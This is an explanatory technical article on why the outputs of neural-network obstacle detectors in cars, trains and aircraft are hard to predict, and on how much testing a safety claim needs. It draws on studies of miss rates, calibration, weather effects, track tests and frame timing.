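# Verifying machine-learning obstacle detection in safety-critical vehicles: why its outputs are hard to predict and how much testing a safety claim needs

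## What a learned obstacle detector does and what verifying it means

An obstacle detector reports objects in or near an automated vehicle's path. It takes data from a camera, a radar or a lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses) and returns a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Older detectors searched the image for features that engineers designed by hand. Current ones use neural networks trained on large numbers of example images. Makers of cars, trains and aircraft want to use these networks where a mistake can kill someone, so somebody has to establish how often a network will fail to report an obstacle.

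A driverless freight train is a good running example because its numbers are simple. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analysed a train with no staff on board that runs on the ordinary, unfenced European network at up to 120 km/h. They set that limit because they knew of no published failure probabilities for camera-based obstacle detection on faster trains. They assumed that twice in 24 hours the train meets either an obstacle or a situation that degrades the sensor data, such as dense fog or a covered lens. Each of these is a demand, an occasion on which the system has to report something. The dangerous failure is a "no obstacle" signal to the train's control unit when an obstacle is there. The rate of two demands a day is an input to the calculation, so an operator whose line has many level crossings would have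 to use a different one.

### From the sensor to the brake

Suppose a person is standing on the track ahead of this train. The camera delivers perhaps ten frames a second, where a frame is one camera image (or one lidar scan). For each frame, the network outputs many candidate boxes, which are rectangles that may contain an object, and gives each a confidence score.

The score is usually not a probability, although it looks like one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the original version of YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used family of detectors, multiplies three terms to get the score: the probability that the box holds any object, the probability that such an object belongs to the given class, and the expected overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Overlap means intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area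 that they cover together. If the class is "person" and the three terms are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.75, the box scores about 0.61, but this does not guarantee that 61 out of 100 boxes with that score contain a person.

Software then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. Several boxes around the same person usually remain, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. Engineers have to tune the overlap limit by hand, as *YOLO26* (2025) points out, and a badly chosen limit can delete the box of a second person who stands close to the first. Some recent networks avoid non-maximum suppression by learning to produce one box per object. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes how training can achieve this by matching each labelled object to a single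 prediction.

Next, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, one for each object. In *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022), a system that looks for other aircraft from the air, the network estimates how far each object has moved since the previous frame. The tracker subtracts that movement from the object's current position. If the result lies close to an existing track, the tracker adds the box to that track. Otherwise, it starts a new one. The track gives the object's speed, and the growth of the box from frame to frame gives an estimate of the time until closest approach. A tracker can also maintain an object's track for a few frames when the detector misses the object.

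The planning software comes last and decides whether to brake. If the detector misses an obstacle, the vehicle does not brake when it should, and a false alarm can cause an unnecessary emergency stop. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, add that reporting an object as farther away than it is has much the same effect as a miss. They count only errors that change the planner's decision, and a falsely detected car in the neighbouring lane may not change it.

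### Training on labelled frames

The network learns what a person looks like from labelled frames. In each frame, someone has drawn a box around every object and assigned it a class. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes resemble the drawn ones. Missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong classes all make the trained network worse, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

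Such material is scarce for railways. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) published *RailGoerl24* because the public rail datasets fell far short of those for roads. It contains 12,205 frames from a test centre in Görlitz, Germany, with 33,556 boxes around people. Another public set, OSDaR23, has 1,534 labelled frames. In *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring*, Dominguez Sanchez, Diaz Ortiz and colleagues (2025) held back 15% of OSDaR23, about 230 frames, for the final test.

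### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the easiest thing to change in a finished detector. Lowering it keeps more faint or half-hidden people in the list, along with more shadows and signposts that the network misclassifies as people, while raising it reduces both groups.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, measured how many false alarms result from minimizing missed pedestrians. They trained four network designs eleven times each and tested the resulting 44 detectors on street scenes that contained 348 clearly visible pedestrians within 22 m, roughly the stopping distance of a car at 30 km/h. For each detector, they found the highest threshold that minimized misses among these pedestrians and counted the "ghost detections" at that setting, meaning false alarms with no pedestrian anywhere near them. The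 best of the 44 produced 0.48 ghosts per image. At ten frames a second, that would be about five a second before any tracker filters them. Seven of the detectors missed a nearby pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01, so for them lowering the threshold had stopped helping. The right threshold also varied widely between training runs of the same design, so anyone who retrains a network has to set it again.

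The best score threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) derives the rule that the threshold should be the lowest score at which the odds of a true detection against a false one are at least the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the system should accept a box even when the odds are a thousand to one against it. These odds can change with distance, and the best threshold then changes too. The odds must be estimated from recorded data and may not hold in other conditions. Two studies tuned thresholds on familiar data and then tested in changed conditions, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that neither guarantees a miss rate in those conditions.

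Later stages of the chain can reduce false alarms with a smaller loss of detections. Ghosh and colleagues placed a second network behind the detector to reject false alarms, which cut them from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image, while the share of labelled aircraft found per frame fell only from 48% to 46%. Another option is to wait until an object has appeared in several successive frames, but this delays detection. In *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019), the system needed 31 successive frames to eliminate false alarms from the head-on test encounters, and longer waits meant that it reported the other aircraft at shorter range.

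### Verification and validation

To engineers, verification means checking whether a component meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it is fit for its purpose, or, in the National Academies' phrase, whether "the right system" was built.

A train's detector might be required to report human-sized objects on the track. Swedish draft regulations for level crossings include roughly this requirement and allow the system to disregard paper and accumulated snow, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). A test with dummies on the track can verify a detector against such a requirement. But a suitcase-sized rock is smaller than a person and might still damage a train. Deciding whether the detector may ignore it is part of validation, and more tests with dummies will not settle that.

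A benchmark can also fail validation. Pedestrian detectors are usually ranked on a subset of test data that leaves out people who appear too small or are too hidden. Feifel and colleagues found that this subset also leaves out some people standing directly in front of the car. When they counted only nearby, clearly visible pedestrians and ghost detections, the network design that had come second on the benchmark came last. Verifying these detectors against the benchmark alone would therefore have ranked them wrongly for use on the road.

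Learned components make this distinction even less clear. A conventional component has a written functional specification, but the National Academies observe that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, which is never complete. A verifier can still check the component against a numerical limit, such as the highest acceptable rate of missed obstacles. That limit needs a unit, which is a source of much confusion.

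### Missed per frame, per demand, per hour

The miss rate per frame is the share of frames containing an obstacle in which the detector does not report it. The miss rate per demand is the share of encounters with an obstacle in which the detector does not report it in time to act. Safety targets normally limit a third quantity, the number of missed obstacles per hour of operation.

Per-frame and per-encounter results can differ widely for the same system. AirTrack missed the other aircraft in about 54% of frames but detected about 96% of encounters. An encounter counted as detected if the system tracked the other aircraft consistently for at least three seconds before that aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 m). Most encounters span many frames, so the system can miss the aircraft in some of them and still detect the encounter.

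Converting a miss rate per frame into a failure rate per demand depends on whether the misses are independent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) considers a car approaching a stopped car. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more lead to a crash, so a crash takes 14 misses in a row. Suppose the detector misses one frame in five. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 in a row is 0.2 to the 14th power, or about 1.6 in ten billion. If instead they have a lasting cause, such as a paint colour that the network handles badly, one stopped car in five goes undetected for the whole approach, and the failure rate per demand is 0.2. The same miss rate per frame is therefore compatible with failure rates per demand that differ by a factor of about a billion.

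*The missing link* (2021), which sets out a template for perception safety cases, draws this distinction for errors in an oncoming car's position. Errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from one frame to the next, while errors caused by the reflectance of the car's surface recur in every frame. Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also suggest that the distinction matters. Once the detector reported the vehicle ahead in about 75% of frames, reporting it in more frames did not prevent more collisions, and the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

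From demands to hours the step is a multiplication:

missed obstacles per hour = demands per hour × miss rate per demand

The freight train faces two demands a day, or about 0.083 per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues take 0.02 to 0.1 as the range of miss rates for a single channel, meaning one complete path from sensor to obstacle report. At 0.04, the train misses 0.0033 obstacles per hour, or one every 12.5 days. Even at 0.02, it misses one every 25 days. Their target is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which allows about 1.2 misses per million demands. A single channel at 0.04 misses obstacles more than 30,000 times as often as the target allows, so their design combines several channels.

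Confusing missed frames with missed demands can produce implausible crash rates. Salvi and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 m, a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames a second, which gives 0.0022 encounters per frame. They multiply this by a frame miss rate of about 0.23 and assume that every miss ends in a crash. The result is 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at 36,000 frames an hour. The assumption is conservative, as they say, because it treats one missed frame as a missed demand, although the tracker in the same case study tolerates eight missed frames.

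On a busy motorway there is nearly always a vehicle ahead, so separate demands are hard to count. Oboril and colleagues instead multiply the hourly rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. According to motorway data they cite, a miss could matter in around 45% of situations. This calculation assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain is an obvious reason to doubt that, because it both blinds cameras and lengthens braking distances.

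### Cars, trains and aircraft

A car has to detect many objects at short range. At 22 m, the distance Feifel and colleagues used, a pedestrian is about 190 pixels tall in their camera images, which gives a network plenty of detail. Crowds and people half hidden behind parked cars make detection difficult.

Trains need a much longer detection range than cars. Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues compare a typical car's braking distance of 70 m with a perception range of more than 1 km for trains, and their own detector reached 250 m. For a train that needs a kilometre to stop, an obstacle first reported at 250 m counts as missed. Distant objects also appear very small in the image. At the test site in *SynRailObs* (2025), obstacles 70 m away measured less than 20 pixels. Four detectors scored between 69 and 74 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure at up to 15 m, but between 42 and 48 at 60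 to 75 m. Rail systems must also assign each object to a track, because a person on the train's own track requires an emergency stop, while a person two metres away on the next track does not.

In aviation, the objects to detect include runways as well as obstacles. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) studies a detector that only has to find the runway during landing, in clear daylight and with the whole runway in view. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting debris on runways among the other uses. Aircraft in flight are difficult to detect because they can appear very small. One that AirTrack detected was less than 15 pixels wide in an image of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels. The background also affects detection. With its second network switched on, AirTrack found 59% of labelled aircraft per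 frame above the horizon, against the sky, and 36% below it, against the ground.

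## Why a detector's behaviour cannot be read off its design

Safety engineers' method for approving software whose failure could kill people depends on reading the code. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, they must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, to the test cases that check those lines, and to the test results. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that this tracing establishes that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extra. ISO 26262 for cars and EN 50128 for railway software call for broadly similar evidence, and for more of it where a failure would do more harm.

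Suppose a train must brake when it exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h. A programmer writes one comparison, a reviewer reads it, and a tester runs the program at 4, 5 and 6 km/h over the limit. Nobody has to test 37 km/h over, because the comparison clearly works the same way at every speed. Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests ran. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Measuring coverage reveals code that no test has run, though whether high coverage ensures correctness is arguable, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges.

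### Where the method fails for a trained network

Nobody can write the equivalent requirement for detecting pedestrians, because it would have to state which combinations of pixel values show a person, including people in wheelchairs, in costumes or behind umbrellas. The National Academies say it is unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car.

Engineers can instead write requirements about the object to be detected. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel did this in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* for a network that finds airport signs in camera images. One requirement was to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. They treated the training images as part of the requirements and had people review them for accuracy and consistency. They concluded that such a network can meet the DO-178C objectives for level D, which suits a device that reads signs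 aloud to a pilot. The same network on an autonomous aircraft would need level B or A, which also call for structural coverage and requirements detailed enough to code from. They found both problematic for a trained network.

Even the level D result gives little evidence of how often the network misses signs. The real-world test set had about 50 images. In the tests for poor light and visibility, the network passed if it reported no sign, because the requirements covered only clear conditions.

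Tracing also fails at the level of the code. In a conventional position estimator, engineers can justify each parameter from physics or a requirement. A detector has millions of weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Durand and colleagues point out that different images activate different subsets of them. A reviewer cannot identify a single weight that implements a requirement such as "detect children".

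Structural coverage is easy to compute for a network but nearly worthless. The program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one test image can run almost every statement. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the program's control flow does not contain what the network has learned. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons (its small computing units) that become active for at least one test image. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as a variant of statement coverage. Very few tests are needed for high neuron coverage. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) recounts an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier. A test set can reach that level and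 still miss several kinds of wrong behaviour.

Sun and colleagues then adapted MC/DC, treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as conditions. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined whether higher coverage on one such measure goes with more revealing tests. It used 200 test sets of 1,000 images, with varying shares of adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool the network). Coverage tended to fall as the share of adversarial images rose, with a correlation of −0.54, whereas it should have risen if higher coverage went with more revealing tests. The experiment covered one image classifier and one kind of attack, so the figure may not carry over to detectors, but it gives a certifier no reason to accept neuron coverage as a substitute.

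A verifier cannot determine how the detector behaves from its code, so they have to run it. Its behaviour is hard to predict for four reasons: the detector is opaque, it is sensitive to small changes in the image, it can encounter conditions missing from its training data, and its confidence scores are unreliable.

### Opacity

An engineer can inspect every weight in a detector and still not know what the detector responds to. Training favours any feature that helps to reproduce the labels, even one that isn't part of the object. The National Academies give the example of a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but used snow in the background as evidence for bears. Such a system scores well on test pictures from the same source, so its score does not show that it relies on snow.

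Something similar seems to have happened with KITTI, a widely used set of driving images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared detectors' scores on the original labels with their scores on corrected labels, which added objects the annotators had left out. Detectors given extra training on KITTI scored far lower on the corrected labels. General-purpose detectors such as Grounding DINO scored higher, presumably because they got credit for finding the added objects. The KITTI-trained detectors had apparently learned the annotators' labelling habits as well as how to recognise objects. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, correcting the labels raised scores slightly, so the problem depends on the dataset.

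The design does not settle the behaviour either, as the differing thresholds in Feifel and colleagues' repeated training runs showed.

Explanation tools such as D-RISE help to some extent. D-RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records how the detector's output changes, which produces a map of the pixels that matter. Researchers usually check such a map by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the detector's score falls. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) notes that deleting pixels creates images unlike those in training, and that earlier studies had not examined whether the results stay stable when the driving environment changes. An engineer can use these maps to find a shortcut like the snow, but not to show that no other shortcut exists.

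### Small changes in the image

Every test of a detector assumes that the detector treats similar images similarly. The National Academies describe this as a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Networks can violate this assumption because they compute each score from weighted sums over very many pixel values. If every pixel changes by an invisible amount, but always in the direction that lowers the sum, the effects add up and the score of a clear detection can drop below the threshold.

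An attacker can calculate a small change to an image that makes a classifier get it wrong. On RobustBench, which measures how often image classifiers stay correct under attack, the National Academies report that researchers had not got much beyond 70% accuracy. This figure overstates the danger from natural causes, because the changes made by rain and camera vibration are not chosen to cause errors. But it shows that a correct result on one image does not guarantee a correct result on an almost identical one. The same sensitivity can make a detector find a pedestrian in one frame and miss them in the next, even when the two frames look alike to a person.

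Ordinary image damage has a more gradual effect on average. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) applied artificial corruptions of increasing strength to a standard image set. Four recent detectors (YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) all lost accuracy steadily as the corruption grew stronger. A verifier can therefore measure accuracy at a few strengths and estimate the rest. But these are averages over thousands of objects, and a detector can still abruptly lose any one of them.

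### Conditions missing from the training data

Training reduces the average error over the training images, so it shapes the network's behaviour only for the kinds of scene in those images, and mostly for the common ones. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, without further adjustment, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Mean average precision, which summarizes accuracy over all thresholds, fell by up to 62.9% at night. Detection of buses declined most and detection of cars least.

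Several limitations affect what the experiment proves. The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so the camera and the streets changed along with the weather. The result for buses is based on only 348 buses, 23 of them in fog. Each detector was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. A manufacturer would also include night images in training, so the experiment is best read as a measurement of how much a detector's performance can drop when its training data omits a condition.

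*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measures how the miss rate of a fixed detector, YOLOv8x, changes between clear days and night within a single dataset. With a threshold chosen to keep the miss rate within 20% on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects in night images. Lowering the threshold brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use.

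Public datasets have gaps. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reviewed eight pedestrian datasets from 2010 to 2020. Three included rain, but none mentioned snow or fog. The three with night scenes did not record whether the headlights were on low or high beam.

Some objects are also missing from the training data. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that a detector can fail on an object of an unknown type by ignoring it or by confidently assigning it to a known class. A car might still brake if its detector labels an overturned trailer a "truck", but it would not brake for the trailer if the detector ignored it. Engineers can add a novelty detector to flag unfamiliar objects, but they can test it only on examples they already have. The National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether these examples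 resemble the unfamiliar objects the vehicle will encounter.

### Confidence scores that do not match error rates

If a detector's confidence scores were reliable, the vehicle could slow down whenever they fell. A detector is calibrated when its scores match its success rate. Engineers usually calibrate a trained detector by fitting a correction on labelled images. The correction holds for similar images, but on other kinds of images the scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ by class, object size and region, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026).

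*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a network that predicts safety from camera images, a task related to obstacle detection. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of safe from unsafe cases and 0.5 is guessing, the network scored 0.94 on familiar images, 0.77 on blurred ones and 0.68 on dark ones. Its confidence was almost useless for telling degraded images from normal ones, scoring at most 0.54 on the same scale. Adding a separate measure of how unusual the input was cut the calibration error from 27.0 to 11.2.

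Such repairs do not always work on other detectors. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that two calibration methods designed for flat boxes in an image did little for detectors that place objects in three dimensions. More importantly, calibration applies only to boxes the detector reports. An obstacle that produces no box has no score, so the detector gives the vehicle no warning of it.

### Eleven cars and a mannequin

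Track tests show how these properties appear in finished vehicles. Hsu analysed tests that the US road safety agency NHTSA supervised in 2020, with eleven vehicles of that model year from ten manufacturers. Each vehicle approached an adult-sized mannequin with swinging arms at 40 km/h. The mannequin crossed from the near side at 5 km/h, ran across from the far side at 8 km/h, stood facing away, or walked away at 5 km/h. The testers repeated these four scenarios by day, at night with low beam and at night with high beam, without street lighting or bad weather. They recorded whether the forward collision warning sounded. Adding up Hsu's counts for all vehicles gives 533 runs:

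| Light | Warnings, mannequin crossing | Warnings, mannequin not crossing | Runs without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 96 of 104 | 78 of 86 | 8% |
| Night, low beam | 54 of 81 | 48 of 71 | 33% |
| Night, high beam | 79 of 96 | 80 of 95 | 17% |

The vehicles differed widely, which the totals do not show. Vehicles 1 and 9 gave a warning in every run. Vehicle 4 gave none in its 19 runs with a crossing pedestrian, which covered all three light conditions, but by day it gave a warning in all six runs with a pedestrian who was not crossing. By day, Vehicle 7 gave a warning in all 11 runs with a crossing pedestrian but in only one of the five with a pedestrian who was not crossing. It did better at night with high beam, when it gave a warning in all 21 runs.

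Vehicle 6 gave a warning in 18 of 19 daytime runs but in none of the 11 runs in the dark with low-beam headlights. A reader could not have predicted this from the owner's manual, which listed small children, people carrying luggage and severe weather as limitations, but not darkness.

Hsu used Fisher's exact test, a statistical test for small samples, to check whether each vehicle responded differently to crossing and non-crossing pedestrians. The test showed a difference for three vehicles by day, one vehicle with low beam, and three vehicles with high beam. A vehicle that never gives a warning passes the test because it responds the same way to both kinds of pedestrian. Vehicles 6 and 8 passed with low beam for this reason.

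Some of the warnings also came too late to be useful. Hsu reports that with low beam, the time to collision when vehicle 11 warned of the running pedestrian averaged 0.06 seconds. At 40 km/h the car covers less than a metre in that time. These runs were in effect misses, although the table lists them as warnings.

### Three cars of the same model

Hsu compared different products, but Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) asked whether three cars of the same model and year behave alike, and whether each behaves the same way when a test is repeated. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, they rented three 2018 cars through a car-sharing service, used the same driver throughout, and planned to run each of four tests ten times per car. They randomised the order of the track tests for each car.

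Only one of the tests involved obstacles. With the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, the cars drove at 40 km/h towards a simulated construction site, where seven traffic cones blocked the lane and a yellow line led out of it. Cars 1 and 3 avoided the cones in all ten runs. Car 2 steered towards them in all ten, and the driver had to intervene. The alarms were less consistent. They sounded in six of the ten runs for one car, three for another and seven for the third, so the same car did not always alert the driver at the same site.

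The largest variation within one car came on a curved track where the lane markings ended and the cars were supposed to ask the driver to take over. Car 2 first asked between 13 and 53 m into the curve in five runs, but drove about 380 m before asking in its other five. All 30 runs on this track still ended in a safe stop. In the apparently easier task of reacting when the car drifted out of its lane, the cars gave neither an alarm nor steering help in half of the 28 valid runs.

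Neither study shows how much of this came from a neural network. A missing warning for a crossing pedestrian could mean that the detector did not report the person, that the tracker estimated the person's path incorrectly, or that the warning software predicted the person would clear the lane in time. Hsu's vehicles also had different headlights and cameras. In the Tesla tests, car 2 had a newer computer, all-wheel drive and different software, and the study contains two conflicting accounts of which car ran which version. Brightness and the angle of the sun also varied. The cars that avoided the cones may have been following the yellow line.

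The variation within one car is harder to attribute to hardware differences, since the hardware stayed the same from run to run. To trace it to the network, a tester would need the network's output for every frame, which an outsider with a rented car does not have. The tests do measure the whole chain from camera to warning, and the cause of a failure makes no difference to someone crossing the road. But a verifier who wants to fix the fault, or to reuse the evidence for another vehicle with the same detector, needs to know which part failed.

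### Can measurement replace understanding?

Durand and colleagues accept that nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, but argue that certification doesn't depend on it. Certifiers could measure the network's performance without examining its internals, as they do with hardware. The applicant would list the operating conditions and how often each occurs, keep a test set that the developers never see, and estimate the probability of failure over those conditions.

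They demonstrated this on a detector that finds the runway during landing and may fail at most once in 10,000 approaches. Their method runs the detector on simulated approaches, fits a simple model that predicts where it fails, and uses that model to choose the most informative approaches to simulate next. It weights failures by how often their conditions occur in operation. After 33 rounds, the estimate was 58 failures in 10,000 approaches. They deliberately stopped early to show what an applicant could do about a failed requirement, such as switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

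Testing a detector on enough representative obstacles can put an upper bound on its miss rate, whether or not anyone understands its weights. Runway detection is an unusually favourable case for getting enough representative data. The developers could train on all 65 airports where the aircraft operates, whereas nobody can collect images of every pedestrian a car will meet. The detector also has a lenient error limit, because other navigation systems and monitors check its output. Even so, the 3,488 images in the unseen test set came from only nine flights, and images from one flight share their weather and light. The worked example varied just two conditions, the distance to the runway and the angle of descent.

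Hsu's results show how little a modest number of tests can establish. Vehicle 1 gave a warning in all 54 of its runs, but a vehicle that misses one pedestrian in 20 would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. Runs on a dry track, however many, also would not show how Vehicle 1 behaves in snow.

The 2025 National Academies report reaches a less optimistic conclusion than Durand and colleagues. It compares the 97% accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is loose because ImageNet accuracy is measured per image, while aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is per flight hour, and many detectors face milder limits, as the runway example shows. But the gap is too large to be removed by a change of units.

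The National Academies committee recommends that engineers design the whole system to meet a target that the network cannot meet alone, for example by adding radar and lidar for situations where camera-based recognition fails. It also suggests using the network's estimate of its own uncertainty to trigger safeguards, which requires estimates that stay calibrated in unfamiliar conditions. For verification, the committee proposes dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and measuring error rates in each, so that good results in common situations cannot hide bad ones in rare situations. A separate team would specify and collect the test data. Testing by scenario would have caught vehicle 6's failure with low beam, provided that someone had listed low beam as a scenario. The committee acknowledges that this approach still assumes the data cover every important kind of variation, which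 nobody can check before deployment.

### Networks with no obstacle output

All of these measurements need a detector that reports obstacles. An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, and its developers train it as a whole to drive well. It may never produce a list of objects, in which case testers have no boxes to compare with labels, no detection threshold to adjust and no miss rate to calculate. If the car fails to slow down for someone at the kerb, the network may not have detected the person, or it may have treated the person as unlikely to step out, and the tester can't tell which from the path.

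Some end-to-end designs report objects as an additional output, and a tester can measure how often this output misses one. The miss rate is weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional system, because the part of the network that plans the path may use other internal signals. It could ignore a reported pedestrian or brake for one who was not reported.

Evidence for these systems therefore comes mainly from driving performance as a whole. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that public evidence consists mostly of benchmark results and that formal verification is much less developed. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while the vehicle is driving. One such mechanism is a separate emergency braking system with its own obstacle detector. The verifier could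 then measure a miss rate again, but only for the backup system.

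## How timing changes what the detector reports

The measurements so far mostly treated frames as separate pictures. In a moving vehicle, frames arrive at fixed intervals, the network takes time to process each one, and the tracker usually waits for several detections before it accepts an object. A detector can therefore find an obstacle in most frames and still report it too late.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) moves 2 m between frames if its camera takes 10 frames a second. The camera's timing is independent of when a pedestrian steps into the road, so the car may travel up to 2 m before the first frame that shows the pedestrian. If the camera had started 50 ms later, it would have taken every frame 1 m further along the road. This offset is called the phase of the frames, and it usually differs between two test drives that look identical to an observer.

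### Small shifts in the image

A one-metre difference in distance changes the image very little. In Feifel and colleagues' images, a pedestrian 22 m away was about 190 pixels tall. Apparent height is inversely proportional to distance, so the same pedestrian would be about 105 pixels tall at 40 m and 107 at 39 m. A person would not notice this change, but it can alter a network's output.

Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that small shifts and changes of scale can drastically change an image classifier's prediction. One cause is how these networks repeatedly reduce an image to a coarser grid, for example by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. The sampling theorem, a basic result of signal processing, requires smoothing away fine detail before such a step. Most networks skip the smoothing,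 so a thin edge may survive or vanish depending on where it falls on the grid.

The camera's pixels can have the same effect. *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (2022) gives an example with a row of four pixels. When an edge between dark and light falls exactly between two pixels, the values are 0, 0, 1, 1, and the network layer marks an edge. If the edge moves half a pixel, the third pixel records a mixture of dark and light, so the values become 0, 0, 0.5, 1, and the layer marks nothing.

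Developers often train on shifted copies of their images to counter this. Azulay and Weiss found that this works only for images very similar to typical training images, and *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small, realistic changes poorly. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) tested several detectors on two datasets and reported that they also have a severe lack of robustness to single-pixel shifts.

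Real video adds sensor noise, blur and changing light to these shifts. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured how often a detector changes its mind, so to speak, between neighbouring frames. They took the objects present in both frames and computed

consistency = 1 − (objects detected in only one of the two frames ÷ objects present in both)

and averaged this over each video. Four detectors scored between 83.2% and 97.1%, depending on the video. At the lower figure, about one object in six appeared in or disappeared from the detector's output from one frame to the next. In one pair of images taken 0.03 seconds apart, a detector found a man and missed a woman, then did the reverse. Its accuracy was the same in both images, three people out of four, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the change.

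A detector's output flickers when it finds an object in one frame and misses it in the next. A detector can be consistent and still unsafe, because one that misses the same person in every frame scores 100% for consistency. A tracker can bridge a one-frame gap, but it cannot recover a person the detector never finds, so lasting misses need a different remedy from flicker.

Detections flicker even when nothing in the scene moves. Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, pointed a fixed camera at model cars and people. The number of objects the detector YOLOv5 found varied by up to 17.4% between neighbouring frames. Removing video compression cut this to 13.0%, and replacing a flickering fluorescent lamp cut it to 8.7%. They attribute the rest to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure and amplification to make the video pleasant to watch.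 The lamp is another reason why phase matters, because it flickers 120 times a second and the brightness of a short-exposure frame depends on the millisecond in which the camera takes it.

At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 0.67 m between frames if its camera records 30 frames a second. A faster camera shortens that distance but may not make the detector's confidence scores steadier. In *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency lights affect detectors, the range of confidence scores for a parked car was the same at 24, 30, 60 and 120 frames a second. That test used one detector and one car, 5 m away in the dark.

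### Reports that describe a past scene

By the time the detector reports an object, the vehicle has moved. The delay between capturing a frame and reporting its contents is called latency, and its variation jitter.

Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed four detectors on the same input. The fastest, SSD MobileNetv2, averaged 144 ms, and its longest time exceeded its shortest by 70 ms. The slowest, Faster R-CNN, averaged 413 ms, with a difference of 128 ms. A car at 20 m/s covers 2.9 m in 144 ms and 8.3 m in 413 ms. Faster R-CNN was also among the more consistent detectors in Tung and colleagues' videos, so choosing a detector for consistency may mean relying on results from an older image.

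In *ALBIREO*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) ran the detector YOLO26x on two small computers that Nvidia makes for vehicles and robots. Without the conversion that developers often use to speed up a network, it averaged 50.9 ms per frame on the newer computer and 111.5 ms on the older one. At that speed, the older computer can't keep up with a camera that delivers a frame every 100 ms. If the software queues the frames, it falls 11.5 ms further behind with each one, and after 10 seconds its reports are more than a second old. If it keeps only the newest frame, it has to skip about one in ten.

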